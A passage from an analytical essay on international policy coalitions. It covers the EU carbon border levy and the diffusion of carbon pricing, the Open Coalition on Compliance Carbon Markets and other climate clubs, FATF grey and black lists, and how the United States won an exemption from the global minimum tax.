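That promise makes it harder to appease the United States, which has sought relief for its exporters. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU acknowledged American concerns about smaller firms and committed to work on "additional flexibilities". An exemption for American goods would now give India grounds to demand the same treatment, and the levy would lose much of its purpose if both countries were exempt.

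The EU has so far preferred concessions that apply to everyone. In autumn 2025 it exempted importers that bring in no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year. This released about 182,000 importers, and the levy still covers 99% of the emissions. The May 2026 draft would also count limited use of international carbon credits towards the price paid abroad. These changes weaken the levy only slightly. The December deal goes further by allowing temporary exemptions for goods in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" that would harm the EU's own market (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). Exporters who expect the EU to use that clause have less reason to accept a carbon price at home.

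The levy's revenue is a harder problem. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's fund, which sends money to poorer countries, the levy takes money from trade with them and puts it into the budgets of the EU and its members. The Commission has proposed spending a quarter of the 2028–2029 revenue on energy-intensive industries in Europe. A government review in Australia, which is considering a levy on cement, instead recommended using the revenue to help developing trade partners clean up their industries. Fischer and Mehling suggest that the EU should at least let the least developed countries meet their obligations at a lower price. These 44 countries have about 14% of the world's people and emit 1.1% of its carbon dioxide.

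The planned expansion has also drawn criticism within Europe. The Centre for European Reform's *Where extending the EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism does* warns that extending the levy to finished goods could turn it into protection for European industry. Nordhaus's club carried the same risk, because its tariff was profitable for members.

### Do countries copy each other's carbon prices?

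Carbon pricing was spreading before the EU had a border levy. The main statistical study of this spread is *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, *Nature Climate Change*, 2023). It concludes that adoption in one country makes later adoption elsewhere more likely, a process known as policy diffusion.

An earlier version, *The International Diffusion of Policies for Climate Change Mitigation* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022), sets out the method. It records when countries adopted a carbon tax or permit market between 1988 and 2020, including state and provincial schemes, and estimates the chance that a country without a carbon price would adopt one in a given year. That chance depends on a baseline for the year, domestic conditions such as income and emissions per unit of GDP, and an index of adoption abroad.

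The index weights each foreign country, and in the version that fitted the data best, the weight is that country's GDP divided by its distance. For example, if a country's index covers only two others, one with a GDP of 4 at a distance of 1 and one with a GDP of 2 at a distance of 2, their weights are 4 and 1. The index rises from 0 to 0.8 if only the first adopts a carbon price, and from 0 to 0.2 if only the second does.

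One country's adoption of carbon pricing raised a neighbour's probability of adoption by several percentage points on average. The 2022 version estimates that a Canadian carbon price increases the chance of an American one by about 11%. The result held when the economists counted only national schemes. When they looked at taxes or permit markets separately, the effect was similar in size but no longer statistically significant. Earlier research that treated them as distinct policies had found no diffusion. The economists argue that countries often decide to price carbon before they choose how.

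A country's carbon price can reduce expected emissions more by slightly raising the chance that a large neighbour adopts one than by cutting the country's own emissions. Suppose a carbon price cuts any country's emissions by 5%. A country that emits 50 million tonnes would save 2.5 million tonnes. If its example raised the chance of adoption by three percentage points in a neighbour that emits 5 billion tonnes, the expected saving there would be 7.5 million tonnes.

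Linsenmeier and colleagues simulated thousands of ways carbon pricing could spread from one country to others. They treated each country in turn as the first to adopt a carbon price, in 1988. For about 85% of countries, the expected emissions cuts abroad by 2019 were larger than the cuts at home. For 76% of the countries that still had no carbon price at the end of 2020, adopting one would be expected to cut emissions more abroad than at home over the following 30 years. These estimates assume that every carbon price cuts emissions by the same percentage, whether it is $2 a tonne or $100.

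Diffusion has a smaller effect across all countries taken together. The same simulations suggest that by 2050 it will have raised the share of countries with a carbon price by about 11 percentage points, and the economists call its likely contribution to wide coverage limited. If a coalition relied on example alone, most countries would take a long time to adopt a carbon price.

The findings bear on Barrett's theory because, if free riding were the usual response to other countries' carbon prices, adoption in one country should make its neighbours less likely to act. *Leadership in carbon pricing encourages other countries to follow*, climatechange.ie's summary of the published article, concludes that free riding does not seem to be the main response. But a government can copy a policy and still free ride by setting the price very low, and a study that records only whether a price exists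 cannot detect this.

### Common shocks and similar neighbours

Two neighbours may adopt the same policy a year apart without either influencing the other. Both may be responding to the same outside cause. A World Bank programme helped several governments prepare carbon markets at the same time, and an international agreement or a jump in energy prices can affect a whole region. The neighbours may also be alike. The Nordic countries adopted carbon taxes within a few years of each other in the early 1990s, when all were rich, had strong environmental movements and faced the same new interest in climate change. Historical research has found that they did influence one another, but the dates alone are little evidence of it.

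The baseline in the model by Linsenmeier and colleagues accounts for shocks that affect the whole world in a given year. They also gave each continent its own baseline to account for regional shocks. Neither baseline accounts for events that affect only a few neighbours, such as the Balkan countries that hope to join the EU, or for lasting similarities between countries that the data on income and trade do not capture.

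They also ran a placebo test, replacing the real distances between countries with random ones. The apparent influence disappeared, so the worldwide rise in carbon pricing alone had not produced the result. But random distances also separate countries that resemble each other, so the test can't show whether neighbours were copying each other or were merely alike.

The EU levy allows a somewhat better comparison because it put much more pressure on some countries than on others. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (Bahí, Fuchs and Reverdy, 2026), a Bruegel working paper, covers 163 countries from 2014 to 2025. It found that countries that sold more of the covered goods to the EU announced significantly more carbon pricing policies after 2019. Each extra percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adoption by about 2%. A shock that affected exposed and unexposed countries equally would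 not produce this pattern.

Similar neighbours remain a difficulty, though. Of the ten countries that Triplicane and colleagues list as most exposed, seven, including Montenegro, Albania, Ukraine and Türkiye, are candidates for EU membership and so have reasons other than the levy to adopt EU climate rules. The average effect is also small for the economies that matter most. India and China are less exposed than Britain, whose covered exports to the EU are 2% of its total exports. If the two studies measure exposure in a similar way, the estimate implies that the levy raised the chance of adoption in India or China by less than 4%. Bahí and colleagues found that the effect was concentrated in high-income and upper-middle-income countries, a group that does not include India.

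The PIK study, by Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz, models what governments would do if they followed their economic interests. In the model, an EU carbon price of $100 without a levy cuts European emissions by 505 million tonnes a year, but production moves abroad and fuel becomes cheaper there, so world emissions fall by only 305 million. Adding the levy raises the worldwide cut to 399 million. Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan then find it worthwhile to match the EU's carbon price, which raises the cut to 691 million. China would join only if the price were below $20.

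PIK's result is much more encouraging than Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's finding that border taxes do little on their own, mainly because PIK's model accounts for how other governments respond. The model predicts that Canada would raise its carbon price to the EU's level, but the Canadian government has recently cut its price, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on the model.

Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz (2024), in *The European Union's CBAM*, also think the levy's influence on other governments matters more than its official purpose of keeping factories from moving abroad. The levy directly covers at most 0.6% of the world's emissions. New or expanded schemes in Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and Vietnam could cover another 12.5%, according to Fischer and Mehling. Only part of that can be attributed to the EU, because many of these governments had started before 2019. The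 number of carbon pricing schemes outside the EU rose from 32 to 57 between the levy's announcement and August 2025, but again only part of the increase can be attributed to the EU.

### Many carbon prices, most of them low

The world had 87 carbon taxes and permit markets by May 2026, seven more than a year earlier, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). They covered just over 29% of greenhouse gas emissions. Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* reports that new schemes had started in India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam, while those in Brazil and Türkiye were still in development. Every large middle-income economy now has a carbon price or plans one.

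The average price was nearly $21 a tonne, about double the price ten years earlier but below the $25 that the IMF economists proposed as a minimum for the poorest members of their group. India's new market covers about 477 million tonnes of emissions from some 490 industrial operators, according to Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets*, but India is one of the countries where Fischer and Mehling expect firms to pay little on average.

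Governments collected $107 billion from carbon pricing in 2025, or about $7 for each tonne of greenhouse gas that the schemes cover. This is less than the carbon price of $21 a tonne, largely because governments give so many permits away. These figures imply that the schemes cover a little under a third of the roughly 53 billion tonnes the world emits each year.

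## Voluntary climate groups and the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets

The EU charges outsiders under its own law, but climate groups formed by several governments usually don't include penalties. Two such groups, the G7's Climate Club and the Powering Past Coal Alliance, are old enough to have a track record. The Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets is newer, but its members include China and the EU. In a compliance carbon market, the law requires firms to hold permits for their emissions. The coalition also admits countries with carbon taxes.

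### The Climate Club and the coal alliance

Germany proposed an international climate alliance in 2021, an idea that Michaelowa (2022), in *Inclusive climate alliance*, traces back to Nordhaus. Interest in a strict club was growing at the time, partly because governments were dissatisfied with the UN talks and hoped that a small group could make emissions pledges stick, according to Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl in *Climate clubs: politically feasible and desirable?*

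The G7 set up its Climate Club in December 2022 and opened it to other countries. It had 36 members by its full launch a year later, but no common carbon price or tariff. The United States, a G7 member, could hardly have joined a club that required a national carbon price, since Congress had never passed one. The club became a forum for sharing good practice on industrial emissions, starting with steel and cement.

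In Nordhaus's model, no country joined a club without a tariff. Dozens of countries joined this one, which is consistent with his result because joining didn't oblige them to do anything they would have wanted to avoid.

Members of the coal alliance make a definite promise to phase out coal power stations that do not capture their emissions and to stop building new ones. Britain and Canada founded the alliance at the UN climate talks in November 2017. A country that refuses to make this promise or breaks it faces no penalty.

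*Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell et al., 2019) estimated that the members' pledges to close coal power stations early would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in total, or about two weeks of the world's emissions. The world's existing coal power stations were on course to emit about 150 times as much over the rest of their lives. Members mined and burned less coal than other countries, and their power stations were older, so giving up coal would cost them less than it would cost China or India. They were also richer, so they could better afford it, and they had more transparent and independent governments.

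Some bigger coal users have joined since. Germany did so in September 2019, months after a government commission had recommended ending coal power by 2038. South Korea joined in November 2025, a few months after electing a president who had promised to end it by 2040. Both countries seem to have used the alliance to announce a policy they had already chosen, though a public pledge may make that policy harder to abandon. The United States joined in December 2023 under President Biden. By 2025 the Trump administration was ordering coal power stations to stay open past their planned closing dates, and the alliance had no way to penalize the United States for it.

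A later study, *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum* (Bi, Bauer and Jewell, 2023), added the observed pattern of joining to a model of the world's energy system. It estimated a less than 5% chance that the alliance would become worldwide under current policies. It also found a risk in member countries. When their power stations stop buying coal, the price falls for steelmakers and other industries, which the pledge does not cover.

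### The Harvard-MIT design

The Open Coalition began as a plan for something much closer to a club. *Building a Climate Coalition* (2025), from the Global Climate Policy Project at Harvard and MIT, proposed that members set a minimum carbon price for steel, aluminium, cement and fertilisers, industries that produce over 20% of the world's carbon dioxide. Members would charge for the carbon in those goods when importing them from non-members, but would not charge one another. The MIT economist Catherine Wolfram chaired the project's working group, which included experts from Brazil, India, Indonesia and Africa.

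The economists modelled two versions. In the first, every member has a minimum price of $50 a tonne and charges outsiders $50. The second uses the IMF economists' tiers of $75, $50 and $25, and all members charge outsiders $75. Neither version allows free permits. The first would fit more easily with the WTO's rules against discrimination, because in the second an outsider's steel could face a charge of $75 while a poorer member's mills paid $25, and a government could challenge that.

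They assumed a membership of 21 countries and the EU, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Australia, Canada, Britain and nine African states, but not the United States. They used two trade models, one in which buyers treat steel from any country as the same product and one in which they do not. A year after the design, the Global Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026) repeated the exercise for the 17 countries that, with the EU, had by then endorsed the Open Coalition.

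| | 2025 design | 2026 endorsers |
|---|---|---|
| Membership assumed | 21 countries and the EU | 17 countries and the EU |
| Annual cut in emissions | 650–770 million tonnes | 557–584 million tonnes |
| Annual carbon revenue | Nearly $200 billion | About $145 billion more than today |
| Rise in members' steel prices | 4–6% | 0.6–1.4% |
| Rise in members' cement prices | 5–23% | 3.0–3.1% |
| Largest fall in members' output | About 2% | 2.5% |

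The two columns use different base years, so small differences between them mean little. But the endorsers achieve most of the cut without India, Indonesia or Australia, very probably because China makes so much of the world's steel and cement. Even the larger cut is only 1.0% to 1.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, though it is about seven times what the EU and its neighbours would achieve with their own carbon price and levy. That comparison somewhat overstates the coalition's advantage, because it assumes that countries such as China, India and Brazil would otherwise not tighten their carbon pricing.

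Nearly all the revenue in the 2025 design comes from members' own factories, and border charges raise $0.2 billion to $3 billion a year, under 2% of the total. Emissions outside the coalition rise by 11 to 23 million tonnes as some production moves there, which cancels at most about 3% of the coalition's cut. A border charge on four industries therefore seems enough to protect members from being undercut. It may not be enough to recruit outsiders, who would pay at most $3 billion a year in total, although they would also lose some sales.

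The Global Climate Policy Project argued that border charges help reduce free riding, and adopted the principle that countries should gain by joining and staying. However, it took the membership as given in its models and, unlike Barrett and Nordhaus, did not test whether any country would do better by leaving.

They relied on inducements as well as the charge. Members could use part of the revenue for a fund at a development bank, lower their trade barriers on clean technology and give poorer members better access to their markets. Mozambique, for example, might gain from a uniform carbon price. It exports over 98% of its aluminium and makes it largely with hydropower, so its metal would be cheaper than 90% of its competitors'.

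### From Belém to Antalya

Brazil's finance ministry kept the plan out of the formal UN negotiations. Senior ministry official Rafael Dubeux said in April 2025 that a formal proposal at COP30 would require unanimity, so Brazil would instead assemble willing countries, according to Congresso em Foco's *Brasil prepara proposta para integrar mercados de carbono na COP 30*. The Salata Institute's *Harvard-MIT research shapes COP30 initiative on carbon market integration* (2025) reports that Wolfram, who was advising the COP30 presidency, presented the idea at a Brazilian event that June.

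The ministry then wrote a declaration of about 400 words, which governments adopted in Belém on 7 November 2025. The declaration, published by the ministry as *Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets*, contains no price, border charge or deadline, although Wolfram argues in Epicenter's *Beyond Paris* (2026), a Harvard podcast, that an agreement among 18 can be more robust than one among 190, which tends towards the lowest common denominator. The signatories agreed to share experience on carbon pricing, on measuring and verifying emissions, and on offsets, which are credits for emissions cut or removed elsewhere. They also agreed to "explore options to promote interoperability of compliance carbon markets in the long term".

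Marques reports in *Global carbon market coalition proposed by Brazil has gained membership* that Dubeux described this as "setting common rules". The text sets no common rules, so Dubeux was expressing a hope for what might follow.

Ten countries and the EU endorsed the coalition on the first day. The Salata Institute put their share of world emissions at roughly 40%, while Marques quotes a Brazilian official who put it at about 20%. The higher figure must be closer, because China, one of the endorsers, alone emits more than a fifth of the world total. The lower figure may count only emissions that already carry a price. By 15 November, 17 countries and the EU had endorsed the coalition, according to *Countries endorse new multilateral coalition on compliance carbon markets at COP30* (2025) from the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), an older forum for governments with carbon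 markets.

Brazil, China and the EU formally launched the coalition in Florence on 7 May 2026, and Germany and New Zealand joined them there. Endorsing the declaration did not make a country a member. The terms adopted at the launch open membership to countries operating a nationwide carbon tax or permit market, according to ICAP's *EU, Brazil, and China formally launch Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets* (2026). The coalition's website describes the rule more loosely, as covering countries "operating or establishing" such systems. Brazil will chair the coalition for two years even though its own carbon market does not launch until 2030, as Eco-Business' *Can the Global South align the world's carbon markets?* points out.

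In September the website listed 11 members. Eight of the 18 endorsers were not among them: Andorra, Armenia, Chile, Guinea, Mexico, Monaco, Rwanda and Zambia. Some of these countries may not qualify, but Chile and Mexico have had carbon taxes for years. Brazil was the only Latin American member, and none were African.

Members met in Wuhan on 14 September and adopted a work plan for 2026 to 2030 and rules for a secretariat. The World Resources Institute attended as an observer and reports that it urged the coalition to bring in more developing countries, cooperate more closely on measuring emissions and test its ideas in voluntary pilot projects (WRI 2026). Bringing in more developing countries matters for the coalition's influence as well as its fairness, because much of the future growth in heavy industry will be in countries that have not yet joined.

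Ministers adopted a second declaration at COP31 in Antalya on 16 November, repeating their aim of making the coalition a main reference point for cooperation on carbon markets. Indonesia and South Korea joined, bringing it to 13 members, with 34 observers, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The secretariat will have no office for the first two years. China will lead its technical work, Brazil its administration and the EU its relations with other bodies. Working groups will deal with market design, with measurement and accounting, and with offsets.

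The Open Coalition has thirteen members, close to the ten large economies that advocates of small coalitions have in mind. But France, Germany and Norway are counted separately from the EU, even though all three take part in its permit market. India, Japan and the United States are not members.

### What the coalition left out

| | Harvard-MIT design | Open Coalition, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
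| Minimum carbon price | $50, or $25 to $75 by income | None |
| Charge on outsiders' goods | $50 or $75 a tonne | None in common |
| Industries | Steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers | No required list |
| Free permits | None | Each member decides |
| Benefits for poorer members | Finance, technology, market access, training | Training and shared experience |
| Measuring emissions | Common system to check members and charge outsiders | Joint work on methods |

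The Global Climate Policy Project stresses that the endorsers have not committed to the policies it modelled. The 557 million tonnes and the $145 billion are therefore estimates of what these governments could achieve together, not results of the coalition.

Leaving out the border charge made it easier to recruit members. Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries were still objecting to the EU's levy at the close of COP31, and China and Brazil would have had trouble joining a group that began by copying it. The EU's carbon price is also far higher than China's, which was another problem.

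The technical work could be important because governments cannot agree on a minimum carbon price until they agree on what counts as a price. The Global Climate Policy Project proposes that they compare "effective carbon cost", the average amount that factories pay per tonne after free permits and similar relief. For steel, the EU's official price is $75 a tonne higher than China's, but the effective gap is only about $35. Each country would also have an expected price based on its income and perhaps on how hard its industry is to clean up. If a country's expected price were $25 and its steelmakers paid $22, the other members might accept that as close enough and stop charging for the carbon in its steel, in which case the shared accounting would have led to a club.

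The effective gap is small partly because European steelmakers receive free permits. As the EU withdraws these permits, the gap will widen again unless China's factories start paying more. It could widen before the coalition agrees on how to measure it.

### A first step, or a club without its engine

Florentine Koppenborg of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) argued in *Nature Climate Change* in January 2026 that the coalition could make climate clubs politically feasible. According to TUM's *Dr Florentine Koppenborg publishes article in Nature Climate Change*, she thinks economists have spent a decade designing perfect clubs that no government could adopt. A loose group of the right countries can meet regularly, learn to trust each other's figures and add obligations later. The Montreal Protocol's members tightened their rules this way. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's results suggest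 that the choice of founders matters a great deal, and no earlier carbon pricing group was led by China, the EU and Brazil.

The opposite view is that the coalition has dropped the incentives that make a club work. Members gain no exemption from the EU levy, and outsiders lose nothing by staying out. Bruegel wants governments to move beyond voluntary pledges and build climate goals into trade and finance, so that cooperation reinforces itself. The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is also weaker than it looks, because the protocol had binding limits and trade restrictions from the start.

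The record so far supports the critics. The countries that joined already had carbon pricing or had passed laws for it, so the coalition has not yet persuaded a country to adopt it. Nor has it held members to their existing policies. Canada endorsed the declaration in 2025, substantially weakened its carbon price for industry in the month of the Florence launch, and was on the list of members by September. At least four older forums exist for governments interested in carbon pricing, the first dating from 2007, and none has produced a common minimum price. The coalition moved from declaration to work plan in ten months, which is fast, but it had no obligations to negotiate.

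Supporters' one good reply is that the coalition may not need a penalty of its own. The EU already charges a carbon levy on imports and Britain plans to, so exporting countries have a reason to want their carbon prices recognised. If the coalition decided which countries' prices count, membership would be worth having. But the EU would have to let other governments influence how it applies its levy, and India could claim the same treatment without joining, under its trade agreement with the EU.

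### The Santa Marta group

Another coalition is testing the same approach on a harder subject, the move away from fossil fuels. More than 80 countries asked COP30 for a roadmap for that move, and oil producers blocked it. Colombia and the Netherlands then invited willing governments to Santa Marta, Colombia, where 57 countries with about a third of the world's GDP met in April 2026, according to the International Bar Association's *Climate’s coalition of the willing* (2026). Brazil, Canada, Nigeria and Britain are among those involved.

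The group is much larger than the Open Coalition and includes countries that earn a good deal from oil and gas, so some members would make a real sacrifice by acting. It does not penalize countries that stay out. One campaigner said the meeting "really did break the dam" on discussing what a transition requires. Seven months later, the governments that had opposed the roadmap in Belém still would not accept one in Antalya. The group's effect on its own members will be easier to judge, by whether Brazil, Canada or Nigeria rejects oil and gas projects that it would otherwise have approved.

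## Money-laundering rules and the global minimum tax

Like the voluntary climate groups, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the world's rules against money laundering, has no formal power to penalize outsiders. It has no treaty and its recommendations are not binding. But when FATF puts a country on a public list, foreign banks may start treating that country's customers as a risk, and most small countries work to get off the list. The global minimum tax on companies penalizes outsiders more directly, because governments that adopt it can collect tax that others leave uncollected. Low-tax countries such as Ireland adopted the tax, but the United States threatened to retaliate and won an exemption.

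### How a public list becomes a cost

The G7 created FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989, together with eight other countries and the European Commission. Its fifteen countries were close to the number Naím recommended for most problems. By April 1990, only nine months later, they had published forty recommendations, under which governments would make money laundering a crime and require banks to identify customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. FATF later added rules on financing terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Its network now includes more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026).

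Governments check each other's compliance through mutual evaluations. A team of experts from other countries reads a country's laws, visits it, and grades both the laws and how well they work. FATF (2025) says the new round, which began with Belgium and Malaysia, puts more weight on results.

A country with serious weaknesses may be put on the "grey list". It must then carry out a plan within an agreed time, under closer monitoring, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). The "black list" is for the worst cases, which in October 2026 were Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and to apply extra checks to dealings with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

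National regulators pass the lists on to banks. After the October 2026 update, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American institutions to consider FATF's position when reviewing their procedures. The EU also keeps its own list of high-risk countries, under a mandate set out in the European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*. Banks have reason to be cautious, since HSBC paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 over failures to stop laundering and sanctions violations.

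Listing tends to harm small economies more than large ones, even when every bank applies the same rules. Suppose a New York bank earns $50,000 a year from handling dollar payments for a bank in a small listed country, and the extra checks cost $80,000. It will raise its fees or close the account. If it earned $5 million a year from a bank in a large listed country, it would pay for the checks and keep the customer.

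### Do listed countries change their laws?

The political scientist Julia Morse has made the best-known case that blacklists can change national policy. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that this happens if investors trust the organisation that compiles the list and the countries on it compete for capital. Banks and investors may then restrict lending to listed countries, which gives their governments a reason to comply. She calls this process "unofficial market enforcement" in her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. Morse found that listed countries made financing terrorism a crime sooner than unlisted ones.

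FATF lists countries because their laws are weak, so they have more left to change than countries that already meet the standard. They are better compared with unlisted countries whose laws were equally weak. Even then, the reason for a reform can be unclear, because a listed government has also promised FATF a reform plan and must report on its progress. If it passes a law the next year, it could be responding to pressure from banks, FATF's supervision, or embarrassment at being listed.

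The results in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021), an early conference draft, cast doubt on the idea that lists work by driving investors away, as did some earlier results. But the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, which would be a severe penalty.

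The disagreement affects who could copy FATF. Almost any respected group could publish an effective list if listing works mainly through peer pressure. But if it works through banks, a coalition needs members that control something outsiders cannot do without, such as access to dollars and euros. Both explanations may be partly true, since a finance minister can fear a loss of investment that never comes.

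At least ten countries, including Nigeria, South Africa, Algeria and Monaco, left the grey list between October 2025 and October 2026 after carrying out reforms. FATF (2026) added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February. It listed Vietnam in June 2023 and put it on notice for slow reform in October 2026 (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). Vietnam has attracted a great deal of foreign investment while on the list, so its government may have felt little urgency to reform.

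Countries have also adopted the rules more readily than they have enforced them. FATF reported in 2022 that the share of countries that had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations had risen from 36% to 76% in ten years, but most still did poorly at preventing laundering in practice. For their 2014 book *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent over 7,000 emails to company-formation firms in some 180 countries, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. FATF's rules required proof of identity, but almost half the replies did not ask for adequate proof. Firms in tax havens obeyed the rules more often than firms in rich countries.

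### Poor states and powerful members

The countries that left the grey list that year include Burkina Faso, Mozambique and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, all among the world's poorest. A country with few trained investigators and a mostly cash economy will struggle to meet standards designed for financial centres like London and New York. When foreign banks withdraw, this harms charities and migrants sending money home as well as criminals. FATF partly accepted this criticism in October 2024, when it decided to focus on its own members, high-income countries and those with large financial sectors, and to list the least developed countries only when they pose a significant risk.

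Members can still be listed, and Türkiye and South Africa each spent more than two years on the grey list. Larger powers have done better. The United States has never been on either list, although a 2016 evaluation gave it the lowest possible grade on identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to fix this, which took effect in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The country's other grades were good enough to keep it below the threshold for review, so favouritism alone does not explain its absence from the lists, but it is hard to imagine banks treating New York as a high-risk place to do business.

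Russia is the clearest example of power protecting a member. FATF suspended Russia in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist it. FATF decides by consensus, and its members include China and India. More than three years after the suspension, the black list still named only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

### A tax that other governments can collect

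The minimum tax is meant to stop multinational companies from moving their profits to countries that barely tax them. The G7 finance ministers backed a rate of at least 15% on 5 June 2021. By October, over 135 jurisdictions had joined the plan through a forum run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (OECD, *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*, 2021). Ireland refused to join until negotiators removed the words "at least", so that the rate could not easily rise later.

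Jurisdictions in the forum do not have to adopt the tax, but they agreed that other members may apply it, including to companies from jurisdictions that have not adopted it, as the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) explains. They therefore accepted the penalty for not adopting the tax before anyone imposed it. The EU never secured similar consent from its trading partners for the carbon border levy.

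The rules cover groups with annual revenue above €750 million. Suppose a company based in country A has subsidiaries in countries B, C and D. The subsidiary in B makes €100 million and pays 5% tax, or €5 million, which is €10 million less than the minimum. (The real rules first allow a deduction for staff and tangible assets.)

| Who applies the rules | B collects | A collects | C and D collect | The company pays |
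|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €5m | €0 | €0 | €5m |
| B, whatever the others do | €15m | €0 | €0 | €15m |
| A but not B | €5m | €10m | €0 | €15m |
| C and D, but not A or B | €5m | €0 | €10m | €15m |

Country B has the first claim to the missing tax, and Country A, where the company has its headquarters, has the second. If neither collects it, C and D may do so under a backstop rule, dividing it in proportion to the company's staff and tangible assets in each. If C has 70% of the staff and 50% of the assets in the two countries, it takes the average, 60%, or €6 million. If C alone had adopted the backstop, it could collect the full €10 million.

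Once any of the others has adopted the rules, B's low rate no longer saves the company money, and B loses €10 million to another treasury. B therefore has an incentive to raise its rate, which reverses the incentive to free ride in Barrett's model. This incentive is also stronger than the one the EU's carbon levy creates, because the rules apply to all the profit a large multinational makes in B, not only to what it earns from sales to members.

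### Who adopted it, and why

In *International Tax Competition and Coordination with a Global Minimum Tax* (2022), the Oxford economist Michael Devereux argues that the G7 alone could probably have achieved a result similar to the global minimum tax without a wider agreement. In his view, the governments that matter are those of the large economies where multinationals have their headquarters, because if they adopt the rules, the countries that host subsidiaries gain by following. He accepts that a wider agreement could make the rules more legitimate.

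The tax lawyer Wei Cui thinks the headquarters countries have little reason to take part. If A adopts the rules, B will respond by raising its own tax to 15%, as in the second row of the table. A's company then pays €10 million more, all of it to B, and A's shareholders are poorer. In *Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax* (2024), Cui argues that the backstop does not change this. C and D can threaten to take the money, but if A responds by adopting the rules, B can still claim the €10 million first. He concludes that most headquarters countries would be better off pulling out, and that the system could unravel even after many countries had joined.

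His argument assumes that governments care about national income, including companies' profits. A finance minister who cares more about tax revenue, or who wants to stop domestic companies from moving profits abroad, may disagree. The EU made adoption compulsory for its members in December 2022, after Poland and then Hungary had delayed the law, which needed unanimous approval because it concerned tax. By the start of 2024, 21 European countries and four others had passed laws for all or part of the system.

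Low-tax countries have largely behaved as Devereux expected. Ireland kept its general rate of 12.5% but raises the tax to 15% for companies above the threshold, and Bahrain, Bulgaria, Hungary, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have done much the same, according to *A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024). Australia and Indonesia had not passed laws when Cui wrote, but have since done so. Indonesia added rules on registration, filing and enforcement in 2026 (Cakra and Nugroho, *Indonesia introduces administrative framework for global minimum tax*, 2026).

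The tax has also been lucrative for them. Ireland expects €5 billion from it in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large windfalls, despite earlier fears that companies would leave. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, asks whether they will compete for companies in other ways, such as lighter regulation. If a haven returns the money to the same companies as subsidies, the higher tax rate will change little.

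### How the United States won an exemption

The Biden administration helped design the minimum tax, but Congress never adopted it. On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump declared that the deal had "no force or effect" in the United States. In the same memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *The Organization for Economic Co-Operation and Development (OECD) Global Tax Deal* (2025), he also told the Treasury to propose measures against countries whose tax rules reached beyond their borders or fell disproportionately on American companies.

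The main grievance was the backstop, which could apply to profits that an American company made in the United States if credits and deductions had brought its effective tax rate there below 15%. Britain, South Korea, Australia and members of the EU had already adopted it.

The House of Representatives passed a bill in May 2025 that included a retaliatory tax known as Section 899. It would have raised American taxes on investors and companies from the targeted countries by five percentage points in the first year and five more each year after that, up to a limit. An investor who received $10 million in American dividends at a common treaty rate of 15% would have owed $2 million in the first year instead of $1.5 million, and eventually as much as $5 million.

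Carrying out the threat would have been costly for the United States too. Congressional forecasters expected the House version to raise $116 billion over ten years, but they expected over 85% of that in the first five and thought the measure would be losing money by the end of the decade. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Remedies Against Unfair Foreign Taxes* (2026) points out that foreign investors could have taken their capital elsewhere, and that about 90% of existing foreign direct investment in the United States came from Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. These allies had the most to lose, which fits Feldstein's point that coercion works best on partners.

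On 28 June, five weeks after the House vote and before Washington had carried out its threat, the G7 (2025) announced a shared understanding that American groups would be fully exempt from both the headquarters rule and the backstop. In the same statement, it called the removal of Section 899 "crucial". The day before, the Treasury secretary had asked Congress to drop the measure, and the final law left it out. The United States used similar threats against the shipping charge that October.

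The wider group then turned the G7's understanding into rules, much as it had in 2021. On 5 January 2026 its 147 members approved a "side-by-side" package. The Government of Ireland's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026) describes the package as delivering on the G7 statement.

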